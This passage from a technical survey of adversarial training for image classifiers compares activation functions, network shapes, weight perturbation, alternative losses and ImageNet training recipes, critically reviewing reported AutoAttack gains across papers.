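| Leaky ReLU | −0.33 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| ELU | −1.50 | −1.60 | −1.93 |

The DeepMind baselines have a standard deviation of about 0.25 points across ten runs, so SiLU's 1.13-point gain with extra photographs and ELU's losses are unlikely to be due to chance. SiLU's 0.60-point gain without extra photographs is weaker evidence, because the best of the five alternatives would appear to beat ReLU by about 0.3 points on average even if none of them had any effect. The differences for leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of zero, are within the noise in all three columns.

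The effect of softplus seems to depend on network size. With TRADES on a ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues measured AutoAttack gains of 1.39 and 1.45 points in the two batch-normalisation modes. Their standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.24 points come from a larger network, but a gain this large in both modes is probably real. On Wide ResNets, six comparisons gave differences between −0.44 and +0.51 points, averaging 0.04. Pang and colleagues infer that smooth functions help most when a network has too little capacity for adversarial training. SiLU's gain on DeepMind's WRN-28-10 doesn't fit that explanation well, although SiLU is a different function.

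They also suggest that CIFAR-10 favours functions that never return negative values. SiLU returns small negative values, so the DeepMind result is a counterexample to that rule too.

Weight decay may explain some of the disagreement. Pang and colleagues had to lower it for some activation functions, including ELU. The DeepMind study compared activation functions only at the usual weight decay, which may have put ELU at a disadvantage.

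*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) traced the problem to batch normalisation, whose layers have a learned scale and shift for each channel. In those experiments, smooth functions beat ReLU only when weight decay was not applied to the scales and shifts. A plausible reason is that decay shrinks the activation function's inputs. Halving ReLU's input simply halves its output, but SiLU is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small enough inputs loses much of the nonlinearity it needs. If so, an ablation that swaps only the activation function in a recipe tuned for ReLU will understate how well the smooth function can perform.

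### Moving capacity out of the last stage

Architecture affects robustness even among standard ReLU networks. In the experiments by Pang and colleagues, DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is 3.1 points more than a ResNet-18 with more parameters, and 0.6 points less than a WRN-34-10 with about seven times as many parameters as the DenseNet.

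In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for a general rule by reshaping the WRN-34-10. This network has three stages of five residual blocks, with two convolutional layers per block. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD training.

Parameter count alone predicted robustness poorly. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack varied by about six points, and some of these networks were more robust than networks with more than 80 million. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half the parameters of the standard WRN-34-10, which came 45th.

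The winner's lead is probably smaller than the ranking suggests, because the winner is the highest-scoring of 125 single runs on the test images. The pattern across stages is more convincing. When Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

Narrowing the last stage worked slightly better than shortening it. The standard network has a width factor of 10 in every stage. Reducing it to 4 in the last stage cut the network to 17 million parameters and raised its accuracy under the same attack from about 52% to 54–55%. None of 25 combinations of the best depths and widths improved on this 10-10-4 shape.

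To compare networks of similar size, Huang and colleagues doubled these widths to 20-20-8 and called the result WRN-34-R. It has 68 million parameters, compared with 66 million for a WRN-34-12 of uniform width. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-12 | WRN-34-R | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 |
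| TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 |
| MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | 1.27 |
| Carmon's method, 500,000 extra photographs | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 |

The gain appears with every loss, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but it is smaller than the search results suggested. With plain PGD training, WRN-34-R leads by 2.26 points under the 20-step PGD attack that guided the search and by 0.85 under AutoAttack.

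The two networks are also equal only in parameters. A 3 × 3 convolution with C input and output channels has 9C² parameters and applies them at every position in the image. Each new stage of a Wide ResNet doubles the channels and halves the image's height and width. A layer in the new stage therefore has four times as many parameters but a quarter as many positions, and its computation stays the same. If the stages have equal depth and width factors W₁, W₂ and W₃, then approximately

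$$\text{parameters} \propto W_1^2 + 4W_2^2 + 16W_3^2, \qquad \text{computation} \propto W_1^2 + W_2^2 + W_3^2$$

These sums are 3,024 and 432 for widths 12-12-12, and 3,024 and 864 for 20-20-8. WRN-34-R therefore does about twice as much computation per image, which may explain some of its advantage. The smaller 10-10-4 network is better evidence for the rule, since it uses about 28% less computation than the standard WRN-34-10 and still did better under PGD.

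*GRAPE* (2026) matches computation instead. It adds hidden capacity to a network during adversarial training, then compares the resulting checkpoints with a fixed ResNet-18 that needs the same or nearly the same computation per prediction. The paper reports the parameter ratio separately. It measures robustness with a 20-step PGD attack and reports improvement relative to the baseline, so a rise from 50% to 51% counts as a 2% gain. These gains are not directly comparable with the AutoAttack differences in the table above.

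### Does the rule depend on weak weight decay?

The runs without extra photographs used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which Pang and colleagues had found too weak. They used plain PGD training with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and brought an ordinary WRN-34-10 to 52.19%, two points above the larger, reshaped WRN-34-R in the first row.

The theory that Huang and colleagues offer gives a reason to expect weight decay and network shape to overlap. It concerns the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. A small L limits what a perturbation can do. For a network with n layers, h_j units in layer j and random Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ_j, they derive the bound

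$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

Narrower layers lower the bound by reducing h, and weight decay lowers it by reducing σ. If a large L is the problem, a network with strong weight decay has less to gain from a narrow last stage. The result with extra photographs is consistent with this, since those runs used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and had the smallest gain in the table. But the extra photographs could also have reduced the gain. Training both shapes at both values of weight decay, without extra images, would separate the two explanations.

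The bound implies that narrowing any stage will improve robustness, but narrowing either of the first two lowered it, so the bound doesn't explain why the last stage should be the one to shrink. It also treats σ as independent of width, although standard initialisation gives wider layers smaller weights, which cancels the effect of width at the start of training. Huang and colleagues therefore measured how much each trained network magnified actual attacks. Narrowing the last stage reduced the network's overall magnification. Narrowing the second stage also reduced it but didn't improve robustness, and narrowing the first stage didn't reduce it.

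They also applied the rule to other network families. It improved VGG-11, an older convolutional network, by 0.8 points under AutoAttack while removing over a third of its parameters. Their table also lists gains for DenseNet-121 and for a network designed by automatic search. However, the four AutoAttack and margin-attack figures after reshaping are identical for these two networks to two decimal places, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

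### Depth, width and building blocks on ImageNet

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, extended the search to ImageNet, where networks usually have four stages. The same group's *RobArch* (2023) had already drawn up 18 design guidelines from experiments at fixed parameter budgets. For the newer study, they sampled networks at random, with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels, keeping to about the 26 million parameters of a ResNet-50. They described each network by the average ratio of width to depth over all stages except the last. For a network with four stages, this is

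$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{W_1}{D_1}+\frac{W_2}{D_2}+\frac{W_3}{D_3}\right)$$

W_i is the number of channels in the 3 × 3 convolutions of stage i, and D_i is the number of blocks. A ResNet-50 has 3, 4 and 6 blocks with 64, 128 and 256 channels in its first three stages, so its W_i/D_i ratios are 21, 32 and 43, with an average of 32. The networks in the top tenth at every attack budget had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, so they were deeper and narrower than a ResNet-50. The DeepMind study had also found that depth helped more than width at similar size.

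Peng and colleagues then trained 20 variants of the ResNet-50, each with a change to the first layers, the blocks or the activation functions. They combined the best changes in a redesigned network. Its first layers, called the stem, reduce the image's resolution more gradually and have 96 channels instead of 64. Its blocks contain squeeze-and-excitation units, which use a summary of all the channels to strengthen some and weaken others. The network uses SiLU instead of ReLU as its activation function.

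The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet under ten-step PGD at 4/255, after single-step training. Peng and colleagues added the changes in the order shown and trained each network three times.

| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain in sequence | Gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.59% | – | – |
| Deeper and narrower stages | 33.87% | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| New stem | 34.90% | 1.03 | 2.49 (gradual reduction), 1.47 (96 channels) |
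| Squeeze-and-excitation | 36.43% | 1.53 | 2.05 |
| SiLU | 39.65% | 3.22 | 3.48 |

The parameter count rose only from 25.7 to 26.2 million. The standard deviations are at most 0.31 points, so the gain from each step is larger than the noise. The stem's gain would have been larger if the changes had been added in another order. Reducing the resolution gradually gained 2.49 points by itself, but the whole new stem added only 1.03 once the stages were deeper and narrower. SiLU was added last and still gained almost as much as it did by itself. Its effect is much smaller than the 9.3 points that Xie and colleagues measured on the same network, although the two studies used different training schedules.

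With multi-step training, the redesign also raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14%, above the 42.00% of a standard WRN-101-2 with almost five times as many parameters. The redesigned WRN-101-2 reached 48.94%, a gain of 6.94 points over the standard version with 18% fewer parameters.

### The same redesign on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 the benefit varied widely with the training recipe. These are AutoAttack results from Peng and colleagues for networks of matched size.

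| Network and training | Standard | Redesigned | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, plain PGD training | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 |
| WRN-28-10, TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | 0.31 |
| WRN-28-10, a million EDM images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
| WRN-70-16, plain PGD training | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| WRN-70-16, a million EDM images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| WRN-70-16, 50 million EDM images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

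The two largest gains start from weak baselines. The DeepMind study reached 50.80% with plain PGD training on a WRN-28-10, 2.35 points above the figure in the first row. Wang and colleagues had reported 63.35% for a WRN-28-10 and 65.54% for a WRN-70-16, using a million EDM images and the same batch size and number of epochs. Measured against those results, the redesign gains 1.8 points instead of 3.45 on the smaller network and 0.8 instead of 1.31 on the larger one. The activation function may explain some of the difference, because Wang's recipe already used SiLU, while the default blocks in *Robust Principles* use ReLU.

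In the last row, the standard network's clean and robust accuracy are exactly those that Wang and colleagues published. If it is their network, both networks in the comparison use SiLU, and the 0.38-point gain measures only the effect of the new shape, stem and blocks. Repeated runs of Wang's recipe on a smaller network had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the gain is about twice the standard deviation expected for a difference between two runs. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the measured gain is much larger, at 1.39 points.

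Squeeze-and-excitation also contributed less on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues tested it on a WRN-22-10 with different reduction ratios, which set how far the unit compresses its summary of the channels. Light compression raised accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 0.76 points, while the strongest compression lowered it by 0.94. They suggest that compression explains why *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* found the units harmful at a ratio of 16. But their network gained 0.51 points at that ratio, so some other difference between the two studies must be at least partly responsible.

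## New losses and regularisers on equal recipes

Researchers have also proposed many new losses and regularisers since 2020. A regulariser is an extra penalty or constraint meant to reduce overfitting. In the DeepMind study, TRADES and MART each beat plain PGD training by only about a point under equal conditions. Of the newer methods below, adversarial weight perturbation has the largest measured gain, 2 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10. Most of the others added about a point or less of robust accuracy, and some mainly improved clean accuracy.

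### Adversarial weight perturbation

PGD training keeps the loss low when an image changes slightly. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) also keeps it low when the network's weights change slightly. Robust overfitting in a ResNet-18 motivated the method. The network ended training with 84% robust accuracy on its training images but only 43% on test images. Up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, moving the weights in a random direction barely raised the adversarial loss. Later, as the gap between training and test accuracy widened, the same movement raised the loss much more.

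The method therefore trains the network to have a low loss even after the worst small change v to its weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{v}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta_i \in S} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|\theta_l\| \text{ in every layer } l$$

The limit on v is proportional to the size of each layer's weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged, so a fixed limit would constrain two equivalent networks differently. If a layer's weights have a norm of 20 and γ is 0.01, the change to that layer can have a norm of at most 0.2.

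For each batch, training takes four steps:

1. Attack the images with PGD, using the current weights θ.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights uphill within the limit. This movement is v.
3. Compute the gradient again at θ + v, on the same adversarial images, and take an ordinary training step downhill.
4. Subtract v, so that the next batch starts near θ instead of at the perturbed weights.

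One uphill step per batch is enough in practice. It needs one more forward and backward pass, which adds about 9% to the computation when the image attack has ten steps.

In *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), adding weight perturbation to TRADES raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack, from 48.6% to 51.7% on a PreAct ResNet-18 (a close variant of ResNet-18) and from 52.7% to 56.2% on a WRN-34-10. On CIFAR-100, the WRN-34-10 gains 1.6 points. The 3.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 is partly due to a fairly low baseline. Compared with the 53.94% that TRADES averaged in "Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training", the gain is about 2.3 points, which is still similar to what DeepMind gained by making its network five times larger.

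### Does it duplicate weight averaging?

Weight perturbation and weight averaging may both work by finding flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that many methods against robust overfitting, including weight perturbation and the DeepMind recipe with averaging, mostly find such minima. If flatness were all that mattered, using both methods would gain little over using one.

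But flatness doesn't fully determine robustness, because two methods can produce equally flat minima and still differ in how much the network has learned. In the experiments that introduced weight perturbation, the early-stopped network had the flattest loss of the methods compared, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images. Its training had stopped at about 60% robust accuracy on the training images, 20 points lower than it would have reached by the end.

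Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, list AutoAttack results for each method on a PreAct ResNet-18.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% | 57.26% | 25.83% |
| Weight perturbation | 81.11% | 50.09% | 54.10% | 25.16% |

Averaging and weight perturbation are nearly equal in robustness, but averaging has two to three points more clean accuracy and needs less computation. These figures come from several papers and codebases, so small differences between them mean little. No network in the list was trained with both methods, so we can't tell from it how much their effects overlap. On this evidence, averaging is the better first choice for a small network, but adding weight perturbation might still help.

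### Squared error instead of divergence

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, changed how the loss measures the difference between two predictions. In TRADES, they replaced the KL term with the squared error between the predicted probabilities:

$$\beta \max_{\delta \in S} \big\| f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_\theta(x) \big\|_2^2$$

They argue that adversarial training makes predictions too uniform around each image. Let p(x) be the true class probabilities for image x. The usual objective pulls the prediction at every x + δ towards p(x), although the true probabilities may shift slightly as the image changes. A better target would be p(x + δ), but nobody knows its value. If D is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, however,

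$$D\big(p(x+\delta), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \le D\big(p(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) + D\big(p(x), p(x+\delta)\big)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so reducing the usual error also reduces an upper bound on the error of interest. Neither KL divergence nor squared error obeys the triangle inequality, but squared error is the square of a distance that does, and the paper extends the argument to cover it.

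The two measures also treat badly misclassified images differently. Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.1 under attack. If a stronger attack lowers the 0.1 to 0.001, the KL divergence more than triples, from 1.8 to 5.9, while the squared error rises by only about a quarter, from 1.28 to 1.62. Squared error therefore gives the network's worst failures less weight in training.

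Pang, Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each loss, using a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the schedule from "Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training". They replaced the cross-entropy with squared error for plain PGD training.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, usual loss | 82.46 ± 0.41% | 48.39 ± 0.14% |
| PGD, squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14% | 49.41 ± 0.27% |
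| TRADES, usual loss | 81.47 ± 0.12% | 49.14 ± 0.16% |
| TRADES, squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05% | 49.44 ± 0.35% |

With TRADES, clean accuracy rises by two points, but the 0.3-point rise in robust accuracy could be chance. With PGD training, robust accuracy rises by one point and clean accuracy hardly changes. The squared-error runs started at a learning rate of 0.05 and the others at 0.1. The difference is reasonable for PGD training, because a preliminary search tried three learning rates with both losses, but the search didn't cover TRADES.

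They also used squared error in the generated-data recipe, training a WRN-28-10 on a million DDPM images. They compared it with Rebuffi's published network, which was trained with the KL term.

| Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL, Rebuffi's network | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| Squared error, β = 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% |
| Squared error, β = 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| Squared error, β = 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% |
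| Squared error, β = 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% |

Clean accuracy improves by two to three points at similar robustness, even though the new runs used half the batch size and no more epochs. The headline result, 61.51% at β = 4, is higher than the average of 61.11 ± 0.27% for the same setting. Using the average gives a fairer estimate of the gain, about 0.4 points. On a WRN-70-16, the best gain in robust accuracy is only 0.16 points, alongside a 1.6-point gain in clean accuracy.

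It is hard to say how much of the clean gain comes from squared error itself. Most of the gain appears only when β is lowered from 6, which also raises clean accuracy in ordinary TRADES. The two losses have different scales, so the same β doesn't impose equally strong penalties. A fair test would vary β for both losses in the same code and compare their robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy.

### Splitting the divergence into two parts

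Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, kept the KL term but changed how it trains the network. They proved that the KL term has the same gradients as a sum of two simpler losses. Let p and p′ be the predicted probabilities for the clean and adversarial images, and let Δⱼₖ and Δ′ⱼₖ be the differences between the logits of classes j and k. A bar marks a quantity that the gradient calculation treats as constant.

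$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} \bar p_j\,\bar p_k\,\big(\Delta_{jk} - \bar\Delta'_{jk}\big)^2 \;-\; \sum_j \bar p_j \log p'_j$$

The first part is a weighted squared error that adjusts only the clean prediction, p. The second is a cross-entropy that adjusts only the adversarial prediction, p′, by pulling it towards p.

Cui and colleagues let the squared error adjust the adversarial prediction as well, and they added information about the whole class to the squared error's weights. The original weights depend on a single prediction, which can be wrong. For example, if the network assigns a clean picture of a cat probabilities of 0.9 for dog, 0.08 for frog and 0.01 for cat, the dog–frog pair gets eight times the weight of the dog–cat pair. Information from other cat pictures can partly correct these weights.

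They tested the new loss with and without generated images and reported the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench at the time. Only the improvement over Wang's EDM recipe with the same network, images and training length is due to the loss itself.

### Three papers from 2025 and 2026

Three recent papers show how some researchers now choose their baselines. They are a small sample, not a survey of the field.

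*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) stores the adversarial version of each image from the previous epoch and penalises the network if its prediction on that version differs from its prediction on the clean image. The penalty is larger when the stored attack still works.

S2O, from Jin and colleagues, adds a penalty meant to reduce correlations between weights, which it estimates from the last layer's activations. This method makes each epoch about 20% slower.

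In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues weaken the training attack on images that the network misclassifies even when the attack has only a tenth of its usual budget. They also attack two augmented copies of each image, blend the attacked copies, and train the network so that its prediction for the blend matches its predictions for the two clean copies, blended in the same proportions.

The table gives the main AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Every run used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. HAT and Cons-AT are earlier variants of adversarial training, and ReBAT is a newer method that includes weight averaging.

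| Method | Network | Baseline | Weight averaging | Robust accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemLoss | ResNet-18 | TRADES | none listed | 48.84% → 49.79% | 0.95 |
| MemLoss | ResNet-18 | HAT | none listed | 47.41% → 49.24% | 1.83 |
| S2O | PreAct ResNet-18 | TRADES | none listed | 48.6% → 49.5% | 0.9 |
| S2O | PreAct ResNet-18 | TRADES with weight perturbation | none listed | 51.7% → 52.4% | 0.7 |
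| S2O | WRN-34-10 | TRADES | none listed | 52.7% → 54.1% | 1.4 |
| S2O | WRN-34-10 | TRADES with weight perturbation | none listed | 56.2% → 55.9% | −0.3 |
| S2O | WRN-28-10, a million DDPM images | Squared-error TRADES | yes | 61.0% → 61.4% | 0.4 |
| Robust Alignment | ResNet-18 | Cons-AT, best of four | none listed | 47.72% → 47.94% | 0.22 |
| Robust Alignment | WRN-28-10 | TRADES, best of four | none listed | 51.88% → 52.10% | 0.22 |
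| Robust Alignment | PreAct ResNet-18 | ReBAT | yes | 50.72% → 51.65% | 0.93 |

All three papers use the stronger weight decay, so they avoid the mismatch that distorted many comparisons before 2021, but their baselines still vary widely. Plain PGD training on a ResNet-18 or its close variant reaches a robust accuracy of 45.83% in *MemLoss*, 46.74% in *Robust Alignment* and 47.1% in *S2O*. Pang, Lin and colleagues averaged 48.39% in 2022. The 2.6-point spread across these four results is larger than any gain in the table.

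The schedule may explain the lowest figure. Mahdi and colleagues trained for 70 epochs with a cosine learning rate, which had reduced robustness by about three points in DeepMind's runs on original images. On CIFAR-100, MemLoss raised TRADES from 21.98% to 24.24%, but plain PGD training on the same type of network reached 25.02% in *Robust Alignment*. Wang, Ye and colleagues copied their settings from "Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training" but evidently didn't reproduce the baseline. Their new method reached 47.94% on a ResNet-18, below the 48.39% that plain PGD training reached in the 2022 paper.

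Some of the gains also shrink or turn into losses under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack than PGD. On a ResNet-18, Robust Alignment beats Cons-AT by 1.35 points under PGD-10 but by only 0.22 under AutoAttack, which is about the size of the standard deviations over three runs. Adding S2O to plain PGD training at a penalty strength of 0.1 gained 2.3 points under 20-step PGD and 1.2 under AutoAttack. At 0.3, the default in most of the S2O experiments, it gained 1.5 points under PGD but lost 0.6 under AutoAttack.

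The measured gain from S2O varied with the baseline. On the WRN-34-10, S2O raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by 1.4 points, but lowered it by 0.3 points when training also included weight perturbation. On CIFAR-100, S2O added 0.7 points without weight perturbation and 1.4 points with it. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether either difference is real.

Most of these comparisons use older recipes without weight averaging, stronger augmentation or generated images. MemLoss has not been tested on a newer recipe. Robust Alignment's test on ReBAT is more informative because ReBAT already includes weight averaging. The new method still gained 0.93 points in that test.

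Of the three, only S2O was tested with generated images. Jin and colleagues took the finished squared-error network with β = 3 and trained it for five more epochs with their penalty. The 0.4-point gain is no larger than the difference between that network and the published one with β = 4. The β = 4 network had 61.51%, though S2O's clean accuracy is higher. Five extra epochs without the penalty would have shown how much of the gain came from further training.

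### Reasons for a simple baseline

Adversarial training can take a lot of compute, which is a good reason to start with a simple baseline. The longest run in Wang's generated-data study lasted 2,400 epochs, 34 times as many as a MemLoss run, and used a larger network. Pang, Lin and colleagues say that limited computing resources kept them to smaller batches and 400 epochs, though they expected longer training to improve their results.

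A simple recipe also makes it easier to study how a method works. If the method changes only the loss in plain PGD training, any difference in the result must come from that change. Wang, Ye and colleagues add that it is unfair to compare such a new method with rivals that include weight averaging and other tricks. They therefore tested the new method first on plain training and then inside ReBAT.

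Mahdi and colleagues also argue against using external data because it isn't always available and would make comparisons with models trained without it unfair. They leave synthetic data and other architectures to future work.

These reasons justify a simple baseline for a first experiment, but they don't show that the gain will remain in a stronger recipe. CutMix's gain, for example, disappeared once a WRN-28-10 was also trained on DDPM images. Saving computation is also a weak reason to leave out weight averaging, which adds very little.

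## ImageNet and pre-trained models

Most of the results so far on augmentation, losses and weight decay come from CIFAR-10 and from convolutional networks trained from random weights. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, usually cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, and researchers often train newer networks on it, starting from pre-trained weights. In that setting, the best augmentation and weight decay depend heavily on the network and its initial weights, and a poor choice can make training fail.

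### A lighter recipe for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. Its attention layers then update each vector using the vectors of the other patches. Unlike a convolutional network, a vision transformer has no built-in bias toward local patterns, so in ordinary training it usually needs heavy augmentation. The standard recipe combines MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing, which covers a random rectangle of the image.

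*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) tested whether this recipe also suits adversarial training. With it, the transformer XCiT-S12 had 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. A ResNet-50 of about the same size, trained by Bai and colleagues, had 35.51%, although XCiT-S12 is six points more accurate than a ResNet-50 in ordinary training.

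To save computation, Debenedetti and colleagues searched for a better recipe using a much smaller transformer and 100 of the 1,000 classes. They then applied the chosen changes to XCiT-S12 on the full dataset, in the order shown.

| Change, in the order added | Clean | AutoAttack | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% | – |
| Budget warmup over 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% | 0.66 |
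| Light augmentation only | 71.70% | 38.78% | 9.42 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.34% | 41.78% | 3.00 |

Light augmentation here means random cropping, horizontal flips and small colour changes. The total gain is 13.08 points, or 12.42 without the warmup, which is the figure in the paper's text. Warmup helped more in the small experiments, where 20 epochs of it added 4.4 points, so the search overstated its value for the larger network.

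The table shows the changes made in only one order. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that strong weight decay helped because they had already removed the heavy augmentation, which also limits overfitting. If so, weight decay would have helped less had they added it before removing the augmentation.

They also compared the full light recipe with the standard one on three other networks. DeiT-S is a plain vision transformer, PoolFormer-M12 replaces attention with averaging, and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that uses design features from transformers.

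| Network | AutoAttack, standard recipe | AutoAttack, light recipe | Clean accuracy after ordinary training, standard | Clean accuracy after ordinary training, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70% | 41.78% | 80.53% | 78.96% |
| DeiT-S | 32.70% | 37.90% | 74.61% | 73.38% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08% | 34.72% | 76.84% | 75.74% |
| ConvNeXt-T | training failed | 44.44% | 79.87% | 77.70% |

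The light recipe lowered all four networks' accuracy in ordinary training, by 1.1 to 2.2 points, but improved their adversarial training by widely varying amounts. PoolFormer gained only 0.64 points, and its training collapsed at the higher weight decay, so that run kept the old value of 0.05.

The training attack may explain much of XCiT's gain. These networks trained against a single gradient step, which can miss the worst perturbations. Debenedetti and colleagues compared the loss L₁ after one step with the loss L₂₀₀ after a 200-step attack:

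$$d_1 = \frac{L_1 - L_{200}}{L_{200}}$$

A d₁ near zero means that one attack step was almost as damaging as 200. With the light recipe, d₁ stayed much closer to zero throughout training than with heavy augmentation, so the network learned from stronger adversarial examples. Heavy augmentation might therefore do less harm with a multi-step training attack, but the researchers didn't test that.

One attack step during training was also too weak for the largest transformer, XCiT-L12. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.78% with one step and 47.60% with two. The one-step model was more accurate than the smaller XCiT-M12 under PGD-10 but less accurate under the first attack in AutoAttack.

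### What all sixteen combinations show

In the small experiments, Debenedetti and colleagues used a factorial design, training a network with every combination of the four heavy augmentations. This allows three different estimates of each augmentation's effect on robust accuracy. The figures below are in percentage points and are derived from their published results.

| Augmentation | Added to none | Added to the other three | Average over all eight pairs of runs |
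|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | −0.66 | +2.98 | +0.63 |
| CutMix | −2.92 | −0.32 | −2.35 |
| RandAugment | −1.58 | −1.82 | −2.28 |
| Random Erasing | 0.00 | −0.68 | −0.51 |

In the factorial results, MixUp lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.1 points without CutMix and raised it by 2.4 points with CutMix, an interaction of 3.5 points. Adding one augmentation at a time would therefore make MixUp look slightly harmful, while removing one at a time from the standard recipe would make it look like the only useful one. A likely reason for the interaction is that, when both methods are on, the image library used in the experiments applies only one of them to each batch by default. Adding MixUp would then halve the use of CutMix, which was the more harmful of the two.

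The design also makes better use of each run. Every average in the last column uses all 16 networks, so its standard deviation is half that of a single run, whereas the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation 1.4 times that of one run. Changing one augmentation at a time would take 40 runs to reach the same precision, eight for the baseline and eight for each augmentation, and would not measure the interactions.

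Training without heavy augmentation and training with Random Erasing alone tied for the best result, at 39.22%. On full ImageNet, adding Random Erasing to the finished light recipe lowered XCiT-S12's accuracy by 1.18 points.

### Starting from an ordinary classifier

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that heavy augmentation can help after all if adversarial training starts from a network already trained normally on ImageNet. They tested ConvNeXt-T, the vision transformer ViT-S, and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, training each against a two-step attack. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S uses convolutions but keeps one resolution throughout, as a transformer does.

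They also trained each network with two kinds of stem (the first layers). A patch stem cuts the image into separate patches, while a convolutional stem reduces the resolution gradually with overlapping convolutions. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, with the changes added from left to right.

| Network and stem | Random weights, cropping only | Ordinary pre-training | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs instead of 50 |
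|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patch | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, patch | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S, patch | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Pre-training added 4.5 to 9.9 points. Heavy augmentation added about 5 points on ConvNeXt-T and almost nothing on the other two networks. Longer training added 2.0 to 5.7 points, with the larger gains on those two networks.

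The order matters here. When Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation, training failed, as it had for Debenedetti and colleagues. The 5-point gain on ConvNeXt-T therefore occurs only in combination with pre-training.

Pre-training may help less in a better recipe. The baseline that started from random weights had a short training run with cropping as the only augmentation. Debenedetti's ConvNeXt-T also started from random weights, but it trained for 110 epochs with flips and colour changes. It reached 44.44%, more than the pre-trained network in the second column of results, despite a weaker training attack. Singh and colleagues didn't train from random weights for 300 epochs, so we don't know how much of the advantage from pre-training would remain.

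Pre-training also takes computation that their comparison leaves out. They count 150 passes through the network per image for their 50-epoch ConvNeXt-T and 220 for Debenedetti's model, but the 150 covers only adversarial training. A researcher who downloads existing weights avoids this computation, but a fair comparison of methods should include it.

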